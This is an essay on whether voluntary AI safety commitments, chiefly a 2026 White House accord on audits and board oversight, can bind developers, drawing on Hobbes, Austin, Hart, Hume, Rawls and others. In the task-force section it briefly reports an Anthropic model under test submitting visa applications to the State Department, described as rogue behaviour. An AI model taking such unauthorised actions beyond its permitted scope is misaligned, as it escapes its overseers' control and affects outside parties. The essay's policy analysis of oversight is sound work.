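# Whether voluntary AI safety norms can bind developers when no accountable body holds authority

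## What have AI developers promised, and what would it mean for a promise to bind?

Voluntary AI safety norms are standards of conduct that the companies building the most capable AI models ("developers" or "labs") have said they will follow, mostly without a law that compels them. A developer that follows them tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release, lets outsiders check the work, and tells others when one of its systems causes harm or nearly does. Governments have brokered some of these promises, and companies have written others themselves. A promise is a norm only if people share it as a standard and use it to guide their own conduct and criticise other people's, so a press release that nobody ever cites against the company that issued it is not a norm.

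The most prominent recent promise is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence in general, so the title does not indicate how capable the models are. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) names the six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company appears in different accounts as xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos among several people who came to the White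 House that day but did not sign.

The Accord has four layers of controls and audits. First, a developer runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. These controls address cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they turn up. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that management fixes the problems. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

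An analysis in the National Law Review compares the arrangement to the testing and auditing that banks, public companies and healthcare firms already undergo. It also identifies many gaps in the page, which sets no penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The page does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The text allows a company to choose and pay its own auditor. It gives the board committee no instructions for the most important case, in which the auditor finds a serious problem a week before launch. None of the four layers expressly makes release depend on the audit or requires the company to tell a government or the people affected when a system does damage.

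It is also unclear whether the Accord gives advice or makes a promise. Eastland points to the word "should": companies should put the four layers in place, and it may make sense to codify them later. That sounds like advice. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a partisan outlet's article that reproduces most of the wording, includes a sentence near the end in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The Accord is probably best read as advice to the whole industry, along with a promise by six firms to follow it.

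Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The comparison to a constitution is weak, since a constitution creates offices and gives them powers, and the Accord creates none. If the Accord is morally binding, a company that breaks its word does wrong even if nothing happens to it afterwards. Many philosophers would accept that about promises in general.

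For its first two months, the Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, administration officials met the six companies and agreed on some. According to a White House statement quoted by the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet and review its compliance with the Accord by that date.

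The companies "agreed" to hire and "committed" to standards, but they only "aim" to hold the one meeting where somebody would ask whether they had kept their word. News reports missed this difference. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes official deadlines for all four goals, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up the committees by the end of January. IT之家 also notes a larger gap, which is that nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are to monitor. All the milestones concern whether something exists, so a company could meet every one on time before its auditor had examined any models.

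### Earlier promises

The Accord follows a few similar undertakings, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, and eight more joined that September (Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the official fact sheet). The signatories promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect the files that contain their trained models, and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. They meant the promises to last until regulation on much the same matters came into force.

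In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. These went further in that each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so just before the Seoul meeting. Meta and xAI were among those that published theirs later.

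These commitments have not become steadily stricter as models have become more capable. The Seoul text includes a condition under which a company must stop, and the Accord does not. But the Accord is more specific about who inside a company has to look at the results, and a board committee with a duty to read audit reports is harder to ignore than a general pledge to be careful. The signatories have also changed. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and in Seoul, but neither signed the Accord.

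The government's role has also changed. In June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered a voluntary process for officials to review the most advanced models before public release. Three months later he endorsed what he called self-policing. Crowell & Moring treat this as a change of direction, although the two could in principle coexist, with officials reviewing the models and auditors the companies' controls.

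### Three things that "binding" can mean

Trump calls the Accord morally binding, and Eastland writes that it carries no legal weight. These claims are compatible because people use "binding" for at least three different properties of a norm. Much of the argument over voluntary commitments comes from switching between these meanings.

A norm is *obligating* if breaking it wrongs a person or group, who then has a complaint against whoever broke it. It is *effective* if it gets people to do things that would be against their interests if the norm did not exist. (If the norm's own penalties were counted, a rule with a heavy fine could never be effective, because the fine makes compliance in their interest.) A norm is *enforceable* if an official can impose a penalty for a breach.

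Take a single norm, that a developer waits for its outside auditor's report before releasing a model, and give it three different histories.

Suppose a developer verbally promises a group of hospitals, without a contract, that it will delay releasing a model. The hospitals plan around this. A rival then launches a competing model, and the developer releases its own early. No official has any authority over the release. The developer has wronged the hospitals, so the promise created an obligation, but it did not change what the developer did, and breaking it carried no penalty.

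Now suppose that nobody made any promise, and that the audit has become a formality that detects nothing and that no customer relies on. The staff would still be embarrassed to ship a model without it, so the company waits two weeks and loses the sales. The norm is effective here, but if the company had skipped the audit, nobody would have had grounds to complain and no official could have fined it.

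Finally, suppose that a ministry can fine any developer that skips the audit, but the only approved auditor is an incompetent firm owned by the minister's brother-in-law. The fine is small, so every developer pays it and skips the audit. The norm is enforceable, but it has not changed any developer's release date, and it is hard to say whom a developer wrongs by avoiding a worthless inspection. If there is a duty to obey the law whatever its content, the example still works with a government that has no claim to obedience.

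In practice, the three properties tend to occur together. Penalties often change conduct, and people who think they owe something to others often deliver it. But these are only causal tendencies, so one has to show that they hold in a given case. The National Law Review analysis observes that voluntary commitments are obviously limited because failing to comply has no legal consequence. That is correct about enforceability, but it leaves open whether the signatories owe anyone compliance and whether they will comply.

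The Accord is not enforceable as it stands, although consumer-protection and state law may apply to some of what the companies say about themselves. Whether it is obligating depends partly on who received the promise, and the text is vague about this. The signatories speak of building a positive future for the American people and the world, and it is unclear how any member of such a large group could release a company from its promise or hold the company to it.

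The December milestones are a poor test of the Accord's effectiveness. Eastland notes that several of the firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had committed to independent evaluators before they signed. If those two have auditors under contract by New Year, that will be weak evidence of the Accord's influence, because they might well have hired them anyway. It would be better evidence if a signatory with no such prior plans hired an auditor, or if any signatory held back a lucrative model because its auditor objected.

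### Authority, accountability and the task force

Two more terms need defining before anyone can say who would enforce these promises.

*Authority* is a recognised power to make, change or apply rules for others. It differs from both force and influence. A robber can force people to hand over their wallets, but no one thinks he has the right to make rules for them. A respected scientist may persuade many labs to run a certain test, but a lab that declines has not disobeyed her.

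*Accountability* concerns what happens to those who act, including those who hold authority. In a widely used definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. All of these parts are required, so a company that publishes a long report nobody can question is transparent but not accountable.

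Under the Accord, each company's managers are the actor in Bovens's scheme and the independent board committee is the forum. The committee can question the managers and judge their answers, and the managers can face consequences because a board can ordinarily dismiss executives. The external auditor can also ask questions and reach a judgement, but it cannot impose consequences, so it is more a supplier of information to the forum than a forum itself. The Accord provides no forum for the company as a whole. If the managers and the board both prefer to launch, the Accord doesn't require them to explain the decision to anyone else, and the public may never see the report on which they based it.

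The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, might be the missing forum. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer-protection and competition regulator); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and two cabinet secretaries as members. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027, after all the Accord's milestones have fallen due.

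Its leaders have talked as if they had authority. In October, after the news that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department, they instructed AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the firms. The leaders added that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs (quoted in full in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said in a television interview that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (summarised in MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

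The comparison with a police officer is flawed because an officer applies existing laws and can arrest people who break them. According to MeriTalk, the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, and its job is to send recommendations to the president. Stan relays a report that its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The White House likewise presented the December dates as things the companies agreed to, so a company that misses one will break its own commitment but will not violate an order.

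A respectable counterargument is that the task force could gain authority without a statute. Authority depends on recognition, so if the labs come to treat the task force's word as settling what they must do, it has authority over them, whatever its charter contains. Clayton also co-chairs a working group on the Accord, which could easily end up deciding what the Accord's vaguer phrases mean. The companies did show up in December and accept dates.

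But they had other reasons to turn up. Ferguson's commission can investigate them for deceiving consumers, and Michael's department is a potential customer. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department body that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement concerning AI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. All these powers come from existing law and don't depend on the Accord. A company that cooperates because these officials could harm it in other ways is responding to influence, perhaps to a threat. It would be evidence of authority if a signatory disagreed with the task force about, say, which "critical areas" its controls must cover, had nothing to fear from refusing, and complied anyway because the decision was the task force's to make. Until that happens, "influence over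 the signatories" seems more accurate than "authority".

The task force reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This is real accountability on Bovens's definition, since the president can question the leaders, reject their advice and replace them. But it runs only upward, and the president signed the Accord himself and has praised it publicly, so he is not well placed to judge whether his officials are too lenient with its signatories. Congressional committees can also question the leaders, but only the president can replace them on the task force.

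The statement that no accountable body has authority over the labs can be true for two different reasons. First, there may be no body with authority. If a developer releases a model before its audit is finished, others can complain, but nobody is entitled to order it to stop. People worried about this want to create an authority or find a substitute for one. Second, a body may have authority but answer to nobody. Its officials can order the developer to stop, but no one can make them explain that order, or why they let a favoured competitor carry on. Giving these officials more power would make matters worse, because they lack a forum where they must explain their decisions.

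In December 2026, the United States has almost no authority over the Accord's own norms. But some people already worry about authority without accountability. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signatories wanted the administration to release its framework for overseeing advanced models. They argued that where the government reviews these models, the public must be able to oversee the government. If the task force's recommendations lead to mandatory reporting that the White House alone administers, the country could go from having almost no authority to having authority without accountability within a few months.

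Under the present arrangement, officials who have no rule to apply may well change what the labs do by announcing that they will not tolerate something, but such an announcement leaves very little for a court to review. If an agency issues a rule or an order, a company can challenge it in court and a legislator can ask on what basis the agency acted.

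## Can a rule oblige anyone if no authority laid it down?

The six companies that signed the Accord set standards for themselves, and nobody has the authority to apply those standards to them. Some philosophers have argued that such standards oblige no one. Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can safely keep a promise unless some power makes other people keep theirs. John Austin argued that having a duty just means that someone has told you what to do and may harm you if you don't.

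### Covenants without the sword

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He accepted that people without a government can see why it would be good to keep agreements and treat others fairly. But pride, partiality and the desire for revenge pull them the other way, and a person who behaves well among people who do not is likely to become their victim. So people keep these rules when they want to and can do so safely. If no power is strong enough to protect them, they may rely on their own strength instead. Hobbes had concluded in an earlier chapter that there is no law without a common power, and no injustice without law.

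Hobbes also considered and rejected some substitutes for a common power. A small alliance does not make its members secure, because a small addition to the other side is enough to beat it. A large crowd does no better if each member acts on his own judgement, and a shared enemy unites people only until they have defeated him. Bees and ants cooperate without a government, but Hobbes pointed out that they do not compete for honour, and that none of them thinks it could run things better than the others.

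AI developers look more like Hobbes's people than like his bees. There are few of them, a small lead could be worth a great deal, and their executives probably think themselves better suited than their rivals to build the technology. Suppose one developer promises to test a model for eight weeks while its rivals test theirs for one. If nothing makes the rivals wait, Hobbes would say that the developer may break its promise to protect itself. But it would lose that excuse if it had some other assurance that its rivals would wait. Hobbes also argues in *Leviathan* that when one party to an agreement has already performed, the other has good reason to perform too. So his argument supports only the claim that an unprotected promise may be too dangerous to keep, which is weaker than the famous line.

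In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), Austin defines a command as a wish that one person expresses to another, where the first is able and willing to harm the second for not complying. To have a duty is to be liable to that harm, which Austin calls the sanction. He thought that "command", "duty" and "sanction" name the same complex idea and emphasise different parts of it, so there cannot be a duty without a sanction. On his account, even the smallest chance of the smallest harm creates a duty, but a reward cannot, because people do not ordinarily say that someone is obliged to do a thing merely because he would be rewarded for it.

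Austin held that law in the strict sense consists of the general commands of political superiors. The highest superior is the sovereign, a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. Austin contrasted these laws with rules that only opinion sets and enforces, such as the law of honour and much of international law. He classed such rules as "positive morality" and would probably have put the Accord there too.

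Austin held that even a polite request is a command if the speaker can and will hurt anyone who refuses. This has an awkward implication for the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of rogue behaviour. If the leaders have the power and the intention to harm a company that reports late, then on Austin's view the company already has a duty to report on time, even if no law entitles them to demand it. His theory also implies that a company has no duty to keep a solemn promise that nobody will enforce.

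### The gunman

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that Austin had confused being obliged to do something with having an obligation to do it. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a gunman who orders B to hand over his money or be shot. B was *obliged* to hand it over, but nobody would say that he *had an obligation* to. The first statement is mostly about B's beliefs and motives: he expected something bad to happen if he refused, and he handed over the money to avoid it. Having an obligation doesn't depend on a person's beliefs or motives. A man whom the army has called up has an obligation to report for service even if he is sure that nobody will catch him, and he still has it if he stays at home.

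A defender of Austin can reply that obligation depends on how likely the harm actually is, whatever B believes. Hart had two answers. First, if "he had an obligation" meant "he was likely to suffer for disobeying", it would be a contradiction to say that a man had an obligation to report for service but was in no danger because he had bribed the court. People often say such things and understand one another. Second, and more fundamentally, people treat the breach of a rule as their *reason* for punishing whoever broke it, and a forecast that they will punish him does not give them a reason to do it.

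So if a developer secretly skips a test it promised to run, and no one will ever find out, it still makes sense to say the developer had an obligation to run it. Austin's argument is not enough to show otherwise.

But Hart conceded to Austin that in a national legal system there might be little point in talking about people's obligations unless officials generally punished offenders. A particular obligation can exist even when nobody will punish its breach, but it does not follow that a whole set of rules can survive if nobody ever reacts to any breach.

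### Hume's rowers and farmers

Two centuries before Hart, David Hume tried to explain how rules could arise with nobody in charge. Two men rowing a boat pull together although neither has promised the other anything. Each sees that rowing is in his interest if the other rows, and each can see that the other understands this. Hume calls such an arrangement a convention in *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He thought that property rules, like languages and money, arose gradually in the same way, as people repeatedly experienced the trouble that came from breaking them.

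Hume sees promising as a further convention, which people need when one must act before the other. In *Of the obligation of promises*, he describes two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, so they work alone and both lose their harvests. People solve this problem by inventing a form of words. Anyone who says "I promise" accepts the penalty of "never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. People therefore keep promises at first out of self-interest. Later, as they see how much everyone depends on the practice, they also disapprove morally of those who break their word.

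Hume argues in *Of the source of allegiance* that promises created obligations before there were any magistrates, and that the first governments probably relied on people's promises to obey them. Against Hobbes, he thought that small societies could live for generations without a ruler. But he thought promises would have "but little efficacy" in large, wealthy societies unless a government backed them, even though they could still oblige people.

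Hume's account of convention only partly fits AI developers. There are only a few of them, which favours a convention, but they are competing for an enormous prize, and Hume thought the growth of riches made government necessary. His rower notices at once when the other man stops pulling, whereas a developer usually cannot see whether a rival has really run a test. His farmers can punish each other by refusing to help next year, but most of the people a dangerous model would harm are not the developer's trading partners, so they cannot punish it this way. A company that breaks a safety promise may lose the public's trust and still sell its model to customers who only want it to work. Outside audits with published results would help developers check each other's tests but would do little to help the public punish a broken promise.

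### Three marks of a social rule

Hume explains why people might start to follow a rule, while Hart explains what it means for a group to have one, starting with the difference between a rule and a habit.

Suppose that all the large developers happen to announce new models on Tuesdays. If one of them announces a model on a Friday, nobody thinks it has done anything wrong. For this pattern to be a rule, members of the group would have to criticise the Friday announcement and demand that the company go back to Tuesdays. They would also have to regard the Friday announcement as a good reason for the criticism. Finally, enough members would have to treat "announce on Tuesdays" as a standard for their own conduct. Hart calls this attitude the *internal point of view*, as opposed to the external point of view of an observer who records what the group does without accepting its rules.

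The internal point of view is not a feeling. Hart gives the example of a hardened swindler who has an obligation to pay his rent but leaves without paying and feels no pressure to pay. This makes the account easier to apply to companies, because one only needs to look at how a company's people use the rule when they make decisions, defend themselves and criticise others.

Hart's account gives three marks that an outsider can look for in any supposed norm among developers.

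The first is *conformity*. Most developers do what the norm requires most of the time, including when doing so puts them at some disadvantage. If a test is easy to run and finds bugs that would annoy customers, everyone running it is weak evidence of a norm. An occasional breach does not show that there is no norm, any more than a burglary shows that there is no rule against theft.

The second mark is *accepted criticism*. When a developer departs from the norm, others object, and the developer responds as if it owes them an answer. It might deny the facts, claim an exception, apologise or run the test late. If the developer replied that its testing was nobody else's business, and its rivals agreed, that would be evidence against the norm. A lack of criticism is harder to interpret, because critics may not know what happened.

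The third, *internal use*, is that people inside the companies treat the norm as a reason when they decide what to do. Good evidence would be a message in which a manager delays a launch because the outside testers have not finished, or a company's report of its own breach that nobody else would have discovered. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a company can publicly endorse a norm that its engineers have never heard of. The better evidence tends to come out only through lawsuits, leaks and former employees.

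A norm with all three marks is a social rule, but some social rules, such as those of etiquette, impose no obligation. People correct one another's grammar without thinking that anyone has an obligation to speak correctly. According to Hart, a group regards a rule as imposing an obligation mainly when there is serious and insistent social pressure behind it. Usually its members also believe that the rule protects something important in their shared life, and recognise that following it may require people to give up something they want. The pressure can consist entirely of disapproval and appeals to shame, without any officials or punishment.

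An obligation of this kind may not be a moral one. A lecturer at Pomona College explains in *Hart's positivism Notes for January 25* that Hart treats it as a further question whether people with a legal obligation are also morally obliged to comply. The same is true of unofficial rules. Suppose the labs had a secret understanding not to hire each other's researchers, and criticised and shunned any lab that broke it. The understanding would have all three marks, but breaking it might benefit the researchers. So the marks can show that developers treat something as an obligation, but to show that a breach would wrong someone, one must also identify who would have a complaint, such as a hospital that relied on the developer's word.

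### "Just this once"

Even a developer that accepts a norm will sometimes meet a case in which following it looks pointless. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, explains why a promise can still bind in such a case. He defines a practice as an activity whose rules set up roles, moves, penalties and defences, as in a game or a trial, and he distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. If a child asks why people are jailed, a parent may talk about keeping everyone safe. If the child asks why a certain man was jailed yesterday, the answer is that he robbed a bank and a court convicted him. A legislator can properly weigh what would be best for society, but a judge cannot convict an innocent man to set a useful example.

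Rawls applies the same distinction to promising. The practice is worth having because it lets people give up their freedom to decide each case on its merits, so that others can make plans. A person who could defend breaking a promise by saying it was best on the whole would defeat that purpose. Rawls says we would wonder whether such a person understood what "I promise" means. He compares the person to a batter who knows that the rule is three strikes but thinks it would be best if he had four this time.

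Suppose a developer has promised that outside experts will test every model before release. The new model is very similar to the last one, the testers are busy for a month, and a rival is about to launch. The chief executive reasonably believes that skipping the test just this once would be best for everyone. Rawls would say that this belief is no defence, even if it is true. She could appeal to an exception for minor updates if the practice already includes one. She could also argue that waiting would be disastrous, for instance because the new model closes a security hole that criminals are using. Or she could try to persuade others to accept a new exception, but then she is trying to reform the rule, and the old one binds her until she succeeds.

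One can test a proposed exception by writing it into the rule. Rawls imagines a system in which officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think this would benefit society. The idea looks much worse as a public institution than in a critic's vague description of a single case, where it can seem tempting, because no one could tell whether a convict was guilty and everyone would have to fear punishment they did not deserve. If a developer wrote a similar exception into its testing commitment, the commitment would read, "We will have every model tested before release, unless our executives think it better not to," and no hospital could plan around it.

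The philosopher J. J. C. Smart complained in 1956 that it is "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. A practical reply is that developers who decide a test is unnecessary will often profit from skipping it, so others have good reason to want a practice that doesn't leave the decision to them. This does not show that an executive who is certainly right to skip a test should still wait for it, though outsiders can rarely distinguish her from one who has wrongly convinced herself that she is right.

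Rawls's argument applies only to some norms. He distinguishes practices from rules of thumb, which summarise what has usually worked and which anyone may set aside in an unusual case. Nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball, because the rules of the game define the act, whereas a developer can test a model without any rule about testing. If it tests only because testing has usually been worth the trouble, it can reasonably skip a test that looks worthless. A promise to test removes that discretion. An agreed rule about what counts as a "tested model" would have a similar effect, since a developer that skipped the test could not truthfully use the label.

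### Shared reasons and shared convictions

Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that Hart's account cannot distinguish a rule from a reason that many people happen to accept. Suppose that every lab encrypts the files containing its trained models, and that engineers at each lab treat the danger of theft as a reason to do so. If one lab stopped, the others would call it reckless, and it would probably admit that the criticism was fair. All three of Hart's marks of a rule seem to be present, yet the labs may be responding to the same danger without following a rule.

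This is a good objection, and the best reply borrows from Raz himself. He thought that a rule is a special kind of reason, a reason not to act on some of the other reasons that bear on the case. If encryption is only a sensible precaution, a lab can stop encrypting a worthless old model without criticism, but if a rule requires encryption, the lab has to encrypt the model anyway or point to an exception. A check for internal use should therefore look especially at cases in which the usual reason for a test is weak or absent. A developer that tests a trivial update because "we test before release" is following a rule, while one that works out afresh each time whether a test is worth the delay is not, even if it nearly always decides to test.

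Ronald Dworkin objected in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that people can agree about a duty without having a convention. Most people share the conviction that torturing children is wrong, and they would still hold it if everyone else began to do it. In a convention, such as driving on the left, each person conforms partly because others do. Hart accepted this distinction in a postscript published in 1994, after his death, and limited his account of social rules to conventions.

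If a rival stopped testing, a lab that tests out of conviction would carry on, while one that tests because the others do would consider the arrangement over. Conviction is more robust in that respect, but it can vary from lab to lab and change when a company replaces its chief executive. A convention gives all the labs a common standard, but also a reason to leave once enough of the others have left. Conviction and convention can reinforce each other, and probably do in some companies. An outsider who sees only that all the labs are testing cannot tell which would continue if others stopped.

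Dworkin also pointed out that people argue about what a duty covers. Churchgoers may agree that men must take off their hats in church but disagree about whether the duty extends to baby boys in bonnets. If a rule consists of what people agree on, there seems to be no rule about bonnets, although both sides claim to know what the duty requires. Likewise, developers might agree that they must test a model before release but disagree about whether they must test one they use only inside the company. Hart could answer that rules have a settled core and uncertain edges, and that people arguing about the edges are partly arguing about what the rule should be. This seems right, but then the three marks can establish only the part of a norm the developers already share.

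### How states bind themselves without a sovereign

Customary international law is the best example of obligation without a sovereign. It consists of rules that states have come to accept through their conduct, whether or not they have written them into a treaty. For centuries before there was a general treaty on the subject, governments refrained from arresting foreign ambassadors, even ones they wanted to arrest, although no world sovereign commanded them to.

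The statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". Lawyers recognise a custom only when states' conduct is widespread and fairly consistent, and states act that way because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*, and without it regular conduct is only a habit. *Opinio juris* is close to Hart's internal point of view.

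The court relied on this requirement in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line equally distant from their coasts, and they cited about fifteen examples to argue that this method had become customary law. The court rejected the argument because nothing showed that the states in those examples had used the method out of a sense of legal obligation. It observed that states perform many ceremonial acts almost without exception, but only out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. If fifteen labs had each commissioned an outside evaluation, it would likewise be necessary to ask whether they did so out of a sense of obligation.

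Courts have to infer a government's sense of obligation from what it says and does. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court said that a rule could be customary without perfect compliance, as long as states generally treated departures from it as breaches, and that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception confirms the rule. Such a defense is the same kind of evidence as accepted criticism. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to object over time may also be evidence that states accept a practice as law, if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. If a developer openly announced that it had skipped a promised test, and every other signatory knew and said nothing, their silence would suggest that they did not regard the norm as binding.

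How any custom begins is a well-known puzzle, because the first states to follow it cannot correctly believe that the law already requires it. Part of the answer is that states often make claims before the law supports them. In 1945 President Truman claimed the natural resources of the continental shelf off the American coast. Other governments made similar claims instead of protesting, and within a couple of decades the law recognized such claims. Likewise, a lab that calls testing an obligation may not yet be describing an existing norm, but it may help create one if others start to talk and act the same way.

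The comparison is limited because customary law has more institutional support than any AI norm. States have dealt with one another for centuries and expect to go on doing so, they employ lawyers who regard custom as law, and their national courts sometimes apply it. Even so, customary law does not always change what powerful states do. When the court ruled against the United States in the Nicaragua case, the United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Yet hardly anyone concluded that it had owed Nicaragua nothing. Governments plainly regard themselves and others as having obligations under these rules. Austin could still insist that the rules are "positive morality" rather than law, but that is a dispute about the word "law".

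### What unofficial rules lack

Hart thought that a society could have rules of obligation without any officials, but that it would soon run into trouble. He called rules that tell people what to do or not to do *primary rules*. *Secondary rules* give people the power to identify primary rules, change them or decide whether someone has broken them. Hart described three problems that a group with only primary rules would have, and matched each with a secondary rule that would fix it.

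The first problem is uncertainty. If people disagree about what the rules are, they have no agreed text or official to consult. The solution is a *rule of recognition*, which says how to tell whether something is a rule of the group, for example because a certain legislature enacted it. Developers need such a rule. Some companies accepted a stopping condition in Seoul and later signed the Accord, which has none. It is unclear whether everyone still regards the Seoul promise as in force, and there is no agreed way to find out.

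Unofficial rules are also hard to change. They develop slowly as habits become obligations, and they fade slowly as people stop objecting to breaches. No one can simply repeal a rule that has become useless. *Rules of change* solve this by giving someone the power to make new rules and abolish old ones. This matters a lot for AI because a test that suited last year's models may miss the dangers of this year's. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could become a rule of change. But the page does not specify how many of them must agree, or whether a company that votes against a standard has to follow it.

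Finally, unofficial rules are inefficient, because no one can settle whether somebody has broken them. Arguments go on indefinitely, and responding to a breach is left to whoever is angry enough to act. *Rules of adjudication* give a person or body the power to decide. Hart thought the lack of this power was more serious than the lack of official punishment, and that societies usually deal with it first. Under the Accord, a board committee can judge its own company's managers. But if Google accused Meta of running a sham audit, neither company's committee could settle the matter for both.

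Hart believed that only a small community in a stable environment, bound by kinship and common beliefs, could live successfully by primary rules alone. He added that people who reject the rules must be a minority, since otherwise they would have too little social pressure to fear.

The leading AI companies meet some of these conditions. There are few of them, and their leaders know one another well. Elon Musk and Greg Brockman helped to found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei worked there before he left to found Anthropic. Researchers move between the companies and take their professional standards with them. But Musk has sued OpenAI, so these ties are not always friendly. The companies disagree about how dangerous their models are, which makes it hard to agree on which tests are essential. Because there are only six signatories, a single company that rejects a norm may be the one whose conduct matters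 most, and developers outside the group never accepted the norm. The environment is also very unstable.

Rules among these companies could be real and create obligations, but without some secondary rules they would probably not last long or keep up with the technology. The power to decide whether someone has broken a rule is different from the power to punish them for it, so secondary rules need not bring back coercion, though Hobbes would say they do. Chess clubs and scientific societies have people who settle disputes but no police. The six companies could agree to let a named panel decide whether an audit was good enough, and to accept its decision. The panel could not fine anyone, but a company that failed the audit would find it much harder to claim that it had passed.

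## Who decides what counts as tested, independent or an incident?

By the end of 2026, each company that signed the Accord is supposed to have hired an external auditor. If one of them hires the consultancy that designed its safety controls, the auditor is external because it is a separate company, but nobody has settled whether it is also independent. A rival could complain that it isn't, but neither company has the power to define "independent".

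The American philosopher John Searle tried to explain how words like these work in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). His formula is "X counts as Y in C", where X is something that can exist without any institution, Y is a status and C is the context in which X has that status. Guala and Hindriks, in *A Unified Social Ontology*, illustrate it with football. During a match (C), a ball that goes into the net (X) counts as a goal (Y). Searle calls this a constitutive rule, because a goal, like Rawls's stolen base, cannot exist without the rules of the game. A regulative rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, governs something people could do without it.

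According to Searle, a thing has a status because people collectively accept that it does, and the status brings rights and duties. In medieval Finland, for example, squirrel pelts were money because people accepted them as money. Someone with enough pelts could buy things that someone with equally warm rabbit skins could not.

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala split Searle's formula into two rules. A *base rule* specifies what something must be like to have the status, and a *status rule* specifies what follows from having it. For an auditor, the base rule might be that a firm is independent if it had no part in designing the controls, has no other large contract with the developer and employs people who know how to test AI models. The status rule might be that an independent auditor may see any evidence it asks for and must report what it finds, and that the developer may tell customers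 it has passed an independent audit only with such an auditor's approval.

The Accord has part of a status rule and no base rule. It requires the auditor to assess the controls and report to the board committee. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited audits, so she would probably gain from strict requirements, but the National Law Review analysis found much the same gap.

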